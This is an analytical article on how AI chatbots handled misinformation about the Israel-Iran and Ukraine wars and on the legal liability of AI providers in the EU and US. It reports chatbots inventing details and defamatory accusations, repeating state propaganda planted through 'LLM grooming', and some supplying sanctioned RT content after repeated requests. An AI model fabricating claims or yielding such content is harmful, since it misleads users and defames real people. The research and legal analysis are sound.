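Since March 2025, anyone on the social network X has been able to tag Grok, the chatbot made by X's sister company xAI, under a post and ask whether it is true. Many people did so when Israel and Iran went to war that June. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* drew on about 450,000 posts that Grok published in English, Arabic and Spanish between 12 and 15 June. The lab, which investigates online manipulation, used another AI model to identify the nearly 130,000 posts about the conflict, almost half of which dealt with misinformation and verification.

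The lab did not check all 130,000 for accuracy. Its error rate comes from a single AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, which people viewed more than 6.8 million times. Users asked Grok about the video 353 times and got 312 replies. Before X displayed a "community note", a correction written by other users, 31% of the replies said the video showed real damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and another 3% said it showed real damage at a different airport. Grok sometimes changed its answer within the same minute. Some replies said the video contained the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", although its only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. Nobody had supplied those words, so Grok made them up. Once the note appeared, Grok cited it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, though a few replies still treated the footage as real.

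Grok did much better with a rumour that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. DFRLab examined more than 170 replies and found that Grok consistently answered that it could not verify the claim.

The same weakness with pictures appeared in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. That day a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed 160 children and five staff. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* documents an answer in which Grok attributed footage of the strike to a 2014 school attack in Peshawar, Pakistan. Another answer placed pictures of the victims' graves in Jakarta. These errors made real evidence look false and gave people a reason to dismiss the deaths, which may do as much damage as mistaking a fake for real.

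ASL19, the organisation behind the Persian-language fact-checking site Factnameh, also found that an answer could depend on the language of the question. When asked in English about an AI-generated video of missiles raining down, Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date. When asked in Arabic, it wrongly connected the video with Gaza. ASL19 describes individual cases and doesn't estimate how common such cases are.

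Its later analysis, ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI*, selects in the opposite direction, because it covers only replies in which Grok named Factnameh. Grok gave three such replies the day before the war, 147 the day it began and 214 the day after. By 8 April it had given 560, in 17 languages. Factnameh had traced the Minab footage to the school within hours, and Grok repeatedly cited that work to people who asked about the strike. So Grok told some users the footage was from Peshawar, but gave others the right answer when it found a fact-check.

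Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, has tested this more directly. Since February 2026, just before publishing a fact-check, its reporters have asked several AI models a neutrally worded question about the claim, then asked again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Some of the 39 entries cover several models, as when Grok, ChatGPT and a Gemini model all accepted a fake picture of an aircraft window as real. Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate. At least eight of the errors concerned the wars involving Iran, Israel or Ukraine, and most of the others concerned British news.

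Of the 39 errors, 32 concerned a picture or video. After Full Fact published its articles, several models corrected their answers, often citing those articles. But two Gemini models still described a fake picture of the Earth as real, and Grok replaced one error about the mayor of New York with another.

Full Fact used the developer API, so it did not test the ordinary ChatGPT service. OpenAI objected to this and said that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures themselves. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and said that its website debunked the same claims when staff tried them. But staff ran this test after Full Fact had published its articles and contacted Google, so it doesn't show how the website would have answered on the first day.

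### Claims that somebody has already checked

Chatbots look far more reliable in an experiment that NPR, the American public broadcaster, ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and the researchers wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. In mid-July 2026 they asked six chatbots with web access the 30 questions in English. NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots did this about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery.

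NPR also compared how often each kind of tool failed completely. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots still failed less often. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the links. Google's summaries debunked most of the falsehoods, while Microsoft Bing's mostly did not. Google disputed the method, arguing that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and that people rarely ask such questions.

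An older audit, *Stochastic lies* by Makhortykh and colleagues, put 28 prompts about the war in Ukraine to three chatbots in October 2023. Between 27% and 44% of the answers departed from what experts considered accurate. The tests differ too much to tell whether NPR's failure rate of about a quarter is an improvement. The 2023 prompts concerned long-running stories, while NPR used recent ones and worded half its questions as if the falsehood were true.

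### Why the results differ

The accuracy of a chatbot's answer probably depends most on whether someone has already checked the claim. Full Fact and DFRLab both found that the same chatbots answered better about the same material after a correction appeared, which is good evidence that the correction helped. NewsGuard had written a fact-check on every narrative NPR used, and chatbots with web access may well have found those articles or similar ones, so the favourable results tell users little about how chatbots perform in the first hour after an explosion. In one of DFRLab's examples, Grok even used accurate CBS News and CNN reports of real strikes to conclude that a fake video of collapsing buildings was authentic.

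The evidence on pictures is less clear than Full Fact's 32 out of 39 suggests, since the organisation may have asked about more pictures than written claims. Pictures are plausibly harder, though, because a rumour contains names that a chatbot can search for, whereas a cropped video of a fire may contain none. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, an American journalism school, told ASL19 that Grok partly guesses what a picture shows from the wording of the question. He recommends asking a chatbot what is visible or what text it can read, and avoiding "Is this real?"

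Products from one company can also behave differently. Google's chatbot, its search summaries and the Gemini models it sells to developers have been tested separately, and a good result for one doesn't show that the others would do well. A provider is responsible for all its products, including the cheap older model a business has built into its customer service. But a test of that model doesn't justify a headline about what people see in the main app.

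The language of a question affects some chatbots' accuracy more than others'. Policy Genome, a Ukrainian-led research project, put seven questions about Russian disinformation to six chatbots in several languages. According to Nilsson-Julien's *Russia's war in Ukraine*, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 29% of its Russian answers, or two of the seven, but gave mostly accurate answers in English and Ukrainian. When the researchers asked Yandex's Alice in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged, a correct reply appeared and then a refusal replaced it. A separate filter probably removed the model's answer, and better training data can't fix that kind of failure.

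### Flooding the web, or a shortage of good pages

There are two competing explanations for why chatbots sometimes repeat state propaganda. Propagandists may be flooding the web so that models absorb their claims, a tactic researchers call "LLM (large language model) grooming". Or a chatbot may find few reliable pages on a topic, a gap researchers call a "data void", and use whatever is there. Pages planted by propagandists could enter a model's training data and affect its answers even without a web search, or they could turn up when the chatbot searches. These two routes are hard to tell apart in tests of chatbots with web access.

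Much of the concern about flooding began with the Pravda network, a large group of Kremlin-linked websites. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids* criticises that report for using obscure prompts, not publishing all of them, and not separating answers that repeated a falsehood from answers that flagged it.

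Its researchers ran their own test in April 2025, putting 13 prompts to four chatbots from two locations, four times each. Of the 416 answers, only 21, or 5%, supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers, or 8%, linked to Pravda sites, and only four of those used the links to support a falsehood. Fourteen of the 34 were answers to NewsGuard's prompts, and 20 were answers to prompts that closely matched specific Pravda stories, such as reports on biological laboratories in Armenia. No answers about the three widely debunked claims in the test linked to Pravda sites. If the network had influenced the models broadly, its sites should have appeared there too.

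This is good evidence against broad influence, but weaker evidence against deliberate flooding. A propagandist has little chance of outranking Reuters on a subject Reuters covers well, and would do better to write about something no reputable outlet has mentioned. That strategy would produce the pattern the researchers found. They acknowledge that people can create data voids artificially.

Demos, a British think tank, tested claims that seem well suited to this strategy. It took 50 narratives from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation that Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded in 2021, and put them to five models in English, German and French. One narrative alleged that Ukraine was using dead soldiers in meat products, a claim that serious newspapers have little reason to investigate. *AI chatbots citing Russian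 propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of the answers served the propaganda, by endorsing a claim or treating it as a legitimate part of the debate, and 52% rejected or debunked it in some way. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without telling the user about the sanctioned source.

Hannah Perry, who directs Demos's digital policy hub, attributes the site's visibility to hundreds of small technical details that its Russian operators added to the articles. Those additions are evidence of intent, but the study doesn't show how much they contributed to the 16.6%, because it had no comparison group of similar articles without them. Some of the models were also small or old. OpenAI replied that the one it supplied had been retired and was only ever available to developers.

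Other findings suggest that both explanations are partly right. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that some failures come from false stories that have spread widely on other websites, and others from direct attempts to corrupt AI systems. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher who commented on NPR's experiment, found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate answers more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. A shortage of reliable sources best explains when a chatbot goes wrong, though deliberate publishing of falsehoods helps explain which ones it repeats.

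A government can also shape AI models' answers without targeting AI. According to NPR, a study in *Nature* found that models answered questions about China's leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English, and linked this to state control of the media. The pattern extended to other countries with little media freedom. In those countries' languages, the state itself causes the shortage of independent pages.

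Providers and fact-checkers can reduce the problem whichever explanation applies. In a survey reported by ASL19, 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked the programs that collect pages for AI systems, and 22.6% did not know whether they did. A provider can exclude known propaganda sites and train its model to state doubts at the start of an answer. When NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, the chatbot attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The caveat that no official source confirmed the figure appeared only in the sixth paragraph of the answer.

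### The EU ban on RT and Sputnik

EU law has one rule that applies without anyone having to judge individual claims. On 1 March 2022 the EU banned content from the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, and it has since added other outlets. Operators may not broadcast this content or "enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute to" its broadcast. The ban covers RT reports whether they are accurate or false, but not falsehoods that a chatbot makes up.

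In July 2026, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "operator" very broadly in the EU's ban on RT. German prosecutors had accused three people of showing RT videos on a blog on four occasions in 2023. The blog was free, and two of the accused had received about €60,000 in donations. *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber)* (CJEU, 2026) held that the ban applies to anyone directly or indirectly responsible for making the content available to the public, regardless of whether they earn money from it, how much they show or for how long. In Germany, a breach can carry up to five years in prison.

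Applying the ban to an AI assistant is harder, because nobody has officially explained how. Maristany de las Casas asked the European Commission to do so in *Talking points* (October 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD). The Commission updated its guidance, *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), on 17 July 2026 to reflect the court's ruling. The guidance applies the ban to search engines, social media and hosting services, but still doesn't mention chatbots.

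ISD asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek questions about the war in five languages and collected 300 answers. About 18% cited sources attributed to the Russian state, a wider category than the sanctioned outlets. The share was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for slanted ones and 24% for questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. It varied little by language. Only two links led to the Pravda network.

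Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, asked chatbots for sanctioned content in June and August 2026. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied summaries, links and word-for-word excerpts, The Insider reports. Gemini and Mistral's Vibe resisted at first but complied after repeated requests. Meta AI refused, which shows that a provider can build a system that refuses such requests. Google already applies the ban in its search engine, and DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) notes that RT and Sputnik websites don't appear in Google's search results in the EU.

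An assistant that reproduces RT's articles on request probably breaches the ban. Anyone in the EU who types the same request can get the same articles, so in practice the assistant makes them available to the public, even though it answers each person in private and the court dealt with a website open to all. Search engines also answer one person at a time, and the Commission considers them covered. A provider could not defend itself by saying that it quotes RT only occasionally, since the court refused to make an exception for isolated publications.

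Quoting RT to correct it is different. The Commission accepts that media may use extracts "in an objective way" to show what the outlets are telling people. An assistant does much the same as a journalist when it quotes an RT headline, identifies the source and explains why the story is false, but not when it produces a daily digest of RT's headlines. However, the court held that the Commission's guidance is not binding, in a case where the guidance was narrower than the law. A provider therefore can't be sure that judges would accept the exception for extracts or extend it from journalists to software, although the EU's commitment to freedom of expression supports some exception of this kind.

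The ban applies less clearly to summaries than to excerpts. The guidance covers "any type of content", including news items, and it would be odd if a provider could avoid the ban by rewording RT's articles. But a fact that both RT and Reuters have reported is hard to call RT's content when an assistant mentions it. The clearest test would be whether the answer depends on an RT article and could replace it for the reader.

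Reposted articles are the hardest to detect. In ISD's test, ChatGPT answered requests in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes by citing, alongside reputable sources, an English-language RT article reposted on an Azerbaijani website. A provider that blocks RT's web addresses will miss such copies, so it would also have to compare the pages its assistant retrieves with articles RT has published.

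## Carrier, host, search engine, speaker or manufacturer: the legal categories

When a false claim harms someone's reputation, the company whose service spread it may owe nothing, may have to remove the claim, or may have to pay damages. The result depends largely on how the law classifies what the company did. Five categories cover most of the possibilities.

| Category | What the company does | Its usual liability for an unlawful falsehood |
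|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Transmits messages without choosing or changing them | None |
| Host | Stores what users post | EU: none until it knows of the content and fails to act. US: usually none |
| Search engine | Finds other people's pages and links to them | EU: usually none before a specific complaint. US: usually none |
| Speaker | Makes a statement itself, or adopts someone else's | The same as a newspaper's |
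| Manufacturer | Makes a product that people use | Liable for injuries that a defect causes, often without proof of carelessness |

The categories apply to what a company does, so one company can fall into several. Telegram is a carrier when it delivers a private message, a host when it stores a channel post and a speaker when it announces a new feature. An AI assistant can combine several acts in one answer by linking to a page, quoting it and adding a sentence of its own.

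A company's legal category determines whether it shares responsibility for a statement that is unlawful under some other law, such as defamation law, which protects people and businesses against false statements that damage their reputation. Many false claims about wars break no law, and for those the company's category makes no difference.

### Safe harbours in the EU

The DSA contains three safe harbours. Article 4 protects a "mere conduit", a service that transmits information or gives access to a network, if it does not start the transmission, choose the recipient, or select or change the information. Article 5 protects caching, keeping temporary copies to speed up transmission. The service must leave the copies unaltered and remove them once it learns the original has gone. Article 6 protects a host that does not know about illegal content, or that acts quickly to remove it after finding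 out. Under article 8, governments can't require any of these services to monitor everything they carry or store.

All three safe harbours cover information provided by a "recipient of the service", meaning a user. The reasons for protecting intermediaries depend on this condition. A host cannot check millions of posts before they appear, and if it is not liable for one, the victim can still sue the person who wrote it. A company that composes a statement has at least some chance to check it first, and the victim has no other author to sue. The DSA's preamble therefore excludes information that the provider supplies itself.

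A safe harbour protects a company against damages and penalties, but not against every court order. The Munich Regional Court pointed out in LG München I (2026), a case about Google's AI summaries, that article 6 leaves national courts free to order a service to end or prevent an infringement. A host may therefore have to delete a post even if it owes the victim no money.

The DSA defines search engines but does not assign them to any of the three safe harbours, so national courts have had to work out their liability. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that a search engine has to act only after a specific complaint about a violation that is obvious at first glance. It reasoned that a search engine normally has no contact with the people who write the pages it lists, and that nobody could make sense of the internet without one.

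### Section 230 in the United States

American law protects intermediaries more strongly. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, nobody may treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a service keeps this protection even when it knows about the material because a victim has complained. The main exceptions concern federal crimes and intellectual property.

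The word "another" in Section 230 limits protection to information that someone else provides, as "recipient of the service" does in the DSA. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A company that helps develop a statement is therefore one of its providers and loses protection for it.

Almost every website contributes something to what its users post, if only the layout, so courts needed a way to decide which contributions make a site legally responsible. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set out the material-contribution test in a 2008 case about Roommates.com, a site for finding flatmates. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and matched people by their answers. The court held that this contributed materially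 to the alleged housing discrimination, so Section 230 did not protect it, though it did protect the site from liability for what users wrote in an open comments box. The court gave the example of a message saying that someone did not steal a painting. An editor who deletes the word "not" would be responsible for the resulting libel, but an editor who only corrects the spelling would not.

Two rulings of 24 March 2026 applied this distinction to AI. Investors had lost money on Chinese penny stocks after seeing fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, one of which falsely showed the television investor Kevin O'Leary promoting a stock-tip group. Smith, Mottahed and Fisher (2026) point out in *How to Survive a Section 230 Defense* that the same judge reached opposite conclusions in the two cases. Section 230 protected Meta in *Suddeth v. Meta*, where the investors complained that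 its algorithms had amplified the advertisements, but not in *Bouck v. Meta*, where they alleged that its generative AI had helped to write them. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, thinks the *Bouck* ruling should worry many company boards.

*Bouck* won't produce a more authoritative ruling soon. The judge later dismissed the case because federal securities law overrode the investors' claims, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026).

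Courts also disagree about recommendations. *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a review of the cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, contrasts two rulings. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, a federal appeals court treated a personalised feed as possibly the platform's own product, while a New York court ruled that selecting posts by algorithm is a protected editorial function. If the New York view prevails, a search engine or social network could rank false war stories without becoming responsible for them, but that protection would not necessarily extend to stories the company writes itself.

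A company that loses the argument over Section 230 may also have to defend the whole case before it can appeal. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed appeals that Meta had brought immediately after a trial court refused it protection (*People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2026). This makes the defence less useful to an AI provider whose protection is doubtful, because much of its value comes from ending a case before the expensive stages begin.

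### Services that do more than one thing

European regulators have begun to assess each function of a mixed service separately. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission designated WhatsApp as a Very Large Online Platform based entirely on its Channels feature, which lets people broadcast to a wide audience (*Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform*, 2026). Channels had an average of 51.7 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. The Commission left out private messages and calls.

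The European Commission put private messaging outside the DSA's definition of an online platform. *European Commission designates Whatsapp as a VLOP under the DSA* (Lacourt, 2026) describes it more broadly as outside the scope of the DSA. But the DSA's preamble lists messaging between individuals among the "mere conduit" services, so WhatsApp can still claim a carrier's safe harbour for private messages.

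The same division should apply to Telegram, separating its private chats from its channels and public groups. Telegram reported 41 million EU users for the six months to February 2024, and Silicon UK's *EU Eyes Telegram User Numbers As It Nears Regulatory Threshold* reported that the Commission was examining how the company counted them. In 2026 Estonia's justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, asked the Commission to designate Telegram because an independent count put it clearly above the threshold, according to Via Baltica's *Estonia*.

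Telegram does not appear on the European Commission's list of designated services as updated on 6 November 2026. The WhatsApp decision suggests that the relevant number is how many people in the EU use Telegram's public features, which may be well below the number who have the app. That gap is probably smaller than WhatsApp's, because Telegram is much more of a broadcasting service. Designation would bring stricter duties, including one to assess risks to society, but it wouldn't change Telegram's safe harbour, because hosts lose protection for a post in the same way whatever their size.

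ChatGPT was harder to classify. The Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, based on its search function's 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission as explaining that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts "including by searching the web".

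The Commission has not yet published the decision itself, and the status of answers that ChatGPT gives without searching is unsettled. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the decision does not separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare it to the designation of Snapchat, which rested on the app's social network and not on its messages. They also suggest the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess even without a separate designation.

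The legal category also depends on where a company places its assistant. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* cites a Commission source who said the conclusion would have been different for an assistant built into a social network, as Grok is. X was already a very large online platform, and the Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommendation systems in January 2026. The same kind of false answer about a war may therefore fall under the rules for search engines if ChatGPT gives it and the rules for platforms if Grok does.

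None of this settles who is liable for a false answer. OpenAI could argue that a search engine is by definition an intermediary service, so the Commission has accepted that ChatGPT is one. That argument is fair for the links ChatGPT returns but weaker for the sentences around them, because the safe harbours protect particular information that a user supplied, and a company can be an intermediary for only part of the text on a screen.

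### German courts on AI answers

Grok's posts on X led to one of the first European rulings on responsibility for a chatbot's statements. On 6 August 2025, Grok posted a reply in German claiming that several campaigning organisations depended heavily on state funding. One of them, an association that denied receiving any public money, went to court. In LG Hamburg (2025), the Hamburg Regional Court prohibited xAI from repeating the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court held that xAI was responsible for Grok's posts because xAI ran the account and had made the statements its own by presenting them there. It also reasoned that readers would not discount a post just because an AI had written it, since Grok described its statements as fact-based.

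The order is only three pages long. The court held no oral hearing, xAI submitted no defense, and the judges did not discuss the DSA. Grok also posts under its own name on a public account, much as a person does, so it is easier to regard as a speaker than a private chat assistant is.

The Munich judgment of 28 May 2026 is far more thorough. It concerned one of Google's search summaries, called "AI Overviews". When people searched for a Munich publishing house with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, the overview began by confirming that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It described subscription traps and frequent name changes, and advised readers what to do. Its first source, a law firm's article about a different company, did not mention the publisher.

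The court held that the overview was Google's own statement, for two main reasons. Google's system had evaluated the search results and presented them in its own words and structure. More importantly, none of the linked pages connected the publisher with the other company. Google therefore could not rely on the host's safe harbour or on the lenient German rule for search engines.

The court found that none of the reasons for the lenient rule applied to the overview. Google can compare its summary with the web pages without contacting their authors. The internet remains usable without AI summaries because the links are still there. If Google escaped responsibility, the publisher would have nobody to sue, since no other website had made the claim. Google argued that sensible users know they must check AI answers. The court replied that a newspaper is liable for a misleading front page even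 if the article inside is accurate, and added that the overview would be much less useful if everybody had to check every link.

The judges left open the possibility that a duty to check an overview arises only after someone complains. They did not have to decide, because the publisher's lawyers had complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed the lawyers to an online form. Three weeks later it asked for more information. Google plans to appeal, according to *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results*.

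Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a different view of AI summaries in a dispute about trade marks and unfair competition. According to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, the court held that users understand such text as a summary of other websites and that the search engine merely provides the technical framework. The firm finds this view closer to how AI search works.

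The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Berlin court had to decide whether the summary was the search engine's own commercial communication, like an advertisement. A company can make a factual statement without advertising anything. The courts do disagree about how ordinary users understand an AI summary, and a higher court will probably have to settle that. But the Berlin court's description doesn't fit the facts of the Munich case, because a text can't summarize websites that don't contain its main allegation.

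### American courts on AI answers

American courts have mostly dealt with false AI answers under ordinary defamation law, without relying on Section 230. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the journalist Frederick Riehl was using ChatGPT to research a lawsuit when it produced a false statement that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights organisation. Walters sued, and lost in May 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) cites as two important grounds that ChatGPT displayed warnings that it could be inaccurate and that Riehl admitted he had not believed the answer.

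The Georgia court also found that OpenAI's efforts to reduce such errors showed it had been neither negligent nor malicious. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, notes that the judge refused to hold a provider automatically liable for everything its model makes up. But he is wary of her reliance on industry standards, since lawyers in later cases could argue at length about what those standards are. The case protects providers less than OpenAI's victory suggests, because many readers do believe what they read, and Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew the answer would be false.

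A newer case tests what happens when the provider does know. Robby Starbuck, an American activist, sued Google over 22 answers its AI products gave between August and October 2025, including false claims that he had committed sexual assault and shot a man in the leg. He says he warned Google publicly in 2023 and 2024, and that its legal department received his letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 answers. On 24 July 2026, the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026).

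Some of the allegations that survived are weak. Starbuck relies partly on output from Google's AI saying that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, but a chatbot's output is poor evidence of what its maker's records contain. Delaware judges ask at this stage only whether a claim is possible, and the judge expressly left its truth for later. The letters are more significant because they could help to prove "actual malice", which American law requires when a public figure sues for defamation and which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. A company that receives a detailed complaint and does nothing is in a worse position than OpenAI was in *Walters*.

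Google sought dismissal on the grounds that Starbuck had not shown that he was damaged, that anyone else received the answers, or that Google acted with malice. It did not invoke Section 230. According to the Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, no court has explicitly extended Section 230 to the output of generative AI. The law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer argue in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) that it does not protect what an AI system generates. Nearly all the relevant rulings come from trial courts, so an appeals court could still decide otherwise.

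### Assistants as products

A court that treats an assistant as a product focuses on its design more than on any particular sentence it produced. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had formed an attachment to a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. Her claims included strict liability, which doesn't require proof that the company was careless. Bloomberg Government's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed, including wrongful death, but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

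Conway accepted that the app was a product so far as the claims concerned defects in it rather than the ideas or expressions it contained. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a model's output is speech, which the US First Amendment would protect. FIRE, which campaigns for free speech, criticises her analysis of that point as cursory on its page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), so no higher court will review either conclusion.

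Her distinction between defects and ideas limits how much the case can help victims of wartime falsehoods. A missing age check or a system that encourages dependence is a design defect, but a statement that a particular army shelled a particular town is an idea, even if a badly trained model produced it. A lawyer could argue that the falsehood resulted from a defect, such as the lack of a step that compares answers with their sources. But that argument could turn almost any false sentence into a product defect, and courts have good reason to resist it.

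The EU has gone further by legislating that software is a product. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data without proving negligence, but they can't claim for a damaged reputation. The directive's preamble also excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product.

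The EU's Court of Justice drew a similar line under the old directive in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on a sore foot for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the false advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An AI provider whose assistant directs a family to a station under fire would probably rely on that judgment. The family could reply that an assistant differs from a printed newspaper because the software itself produced the wrong answer and the provider could have designed it to decline. No court has yet decided the question.

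### Should assistants count as intermediaries?

The best case for treating AI assistants as intermediaries begins with how people use them. Someone who asks an assistant what happened at the front wants information from news sites, just as a search engine user does. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), which argued for ChatGPT's designation before it happened, holds that legal treatment should depend on this function and not on the form of the answer. Search engines already choose, rank and shorten other people's text automatically. If they keep their protection when they show two lines from a page, it seems arbitrary to remove it when they combine lines from several pages into a paragraph.

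A provider also can't review an answer before somebody asks for it. If it were liable for every mistake, it would have a strong incentive to refuse questions about named people, recent attacks or disputed events, which are the questions civilians in a war most need help with. Grünecker adds that the EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content does not treat providers as having written everything their models produce, and focuses on transparency and managing risk. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* makes an American version of the case, citing *Ryan v. X Corp.*, where a court held that a platform keeps Section 230 protection when it uses generative AI to moderate posts.

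*Ryan* is weak support for this argument because it concerned decisions about other people's posts, not text that the AI writes. Verfassungsblog's argument that ChatGPT is a host depends on ChatGPT storing users' feedback, which would make OpenAI a host of the feedback but not of the answer. The comparison with search results is much stronger, and it holds as long as the answer stays close to what the pages contain.

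The case against intermediary status starts from the wording of both laws. When a model invents an allegation, no user or website provided it. Under the material-contribution test, the provider's system has contributed everything that makes the sentence unlawful, which is more than an editor does by deleting "not". Intermediary status would also leave the victim without a remedy, as the Munich court observed, since the only other person involved is the one who asked the question. The provider also chooses the training, sources and instructions, and earns money from answers that people prefer to a list of links.

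On balance, the case for treating an AI answer as someone else's words is stronger for quotations and links than for sentences that the sources don't support. Liability may make providers too cautious, but courts can address that without pretending that someone else wrote the answer. A speaker isn't necessarily liable for every error. Under American law, liability depends on whether the speaker was at fault, and the Munich court was willing to consider a duty that begins with a complaint. Rules of this kind can protect useful answers and still hold a provider responsible when it ignores a well-founded objection.

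The user's part in an answer also matters. A user who pastes a false accusation into an assistant and asks for a translation has supplied the accusation, and the provider is close to being an intermediary. If the user asks a neutral question and receives an accusation, it came from the provider's system. A leading question falls in between, and the record of the conversation will often be the best evidence of where the accusation came from.

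### A false claim about a railway station

Suppose a missile hits a railway station full of evacuees. A Telegram channel then reports that Captain K, a real Ukrainian officer, ordered the strike, when in fact he was in hospital that week. The captain can sue for libel. If the post had blamed only "the Ukrainian army", probably nobody could sue, because American courts do not let a government sue for libel and a claim about a whole army rarely identifies one person. The likely results below assume that a court in each place agrees to hear the captain's case.

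| Where the claim appears | Likely result in the EU | Likely result in the US |
|---|---|---|
| A channel post | Telegram is safe until it learns of the illegal post, then has to remove it | Section 230 protects Telegram, even after a complaint |
| A search link to the post | The search engine is safe unless a complaint shows an obvious violation | Section 230 protects the search engine |
| A quotation in an assistant's answer | Uncertain. The provider is safer if the answer attributes the claim and doesn't endorse it | Section 230 probably covers the quotation, but not the provider's own comments |
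| The assistant's own sentence | The provider is a speaker, and a court can prohibit the sentence | Section 230 probably does not apply, and the captain has to prove fault |

The channel post is the simplest case. The author is liable everywhere, though the captain would have to find out who that is. Telegram is a host, and a complaint with his hospital records would give it the knowledge that ends its protection in the EU. In the United States the complaint would not end Telegram's protection, even if the post included a fake video. Sokhal's *Missiles That Never Flew* explains that Section 230 generally shields platforms from liability for AI-generated war footage that users share.

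A search engine that links to the post is even better protected in Germany than Telegram, because the violation has to be obvious at first glance. It is seldom obvious who ordered a missile strike. The hospital records might make the violation obvious, but the captain's denial alone would not. Courts in other EU countries may set a different standard.

The quotation is the hardest to classify. An assistant might write, "A Telegram channel blames Captain K, but no official source confirms this." Readers can see that the claim is the channel's, and German courts are reluctant to find that a company has adopted someone else's words. If the assistant instead begins "Yes, Captain K ordered the strike" and then quotes the channel, it has given its own answer, as Google's overview did in Munich. American law would separate the quoted words, which come from another information content provider, from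 the assistant's own "Yes."

In the last case, the assistant writes that Captain K ordered the strike, although no page it found mentions him. The Hamburg and Munich rulings point to liability in Germany, where the captain could get an injunction without proving that the provider was careless, though he would normally have to show fault to get damages. An American court might well treat an officer as a public official, in which case he would have to prove actual malice. He would probably lose a claim over the first answer, for much the same reasons as Walters did. His chances would improve if he sent the provider proof that the answer was wrong and the assistant went on accusing him. A railway worker in the same position would have an easier case, because private individuals can generally win by proving negligence.

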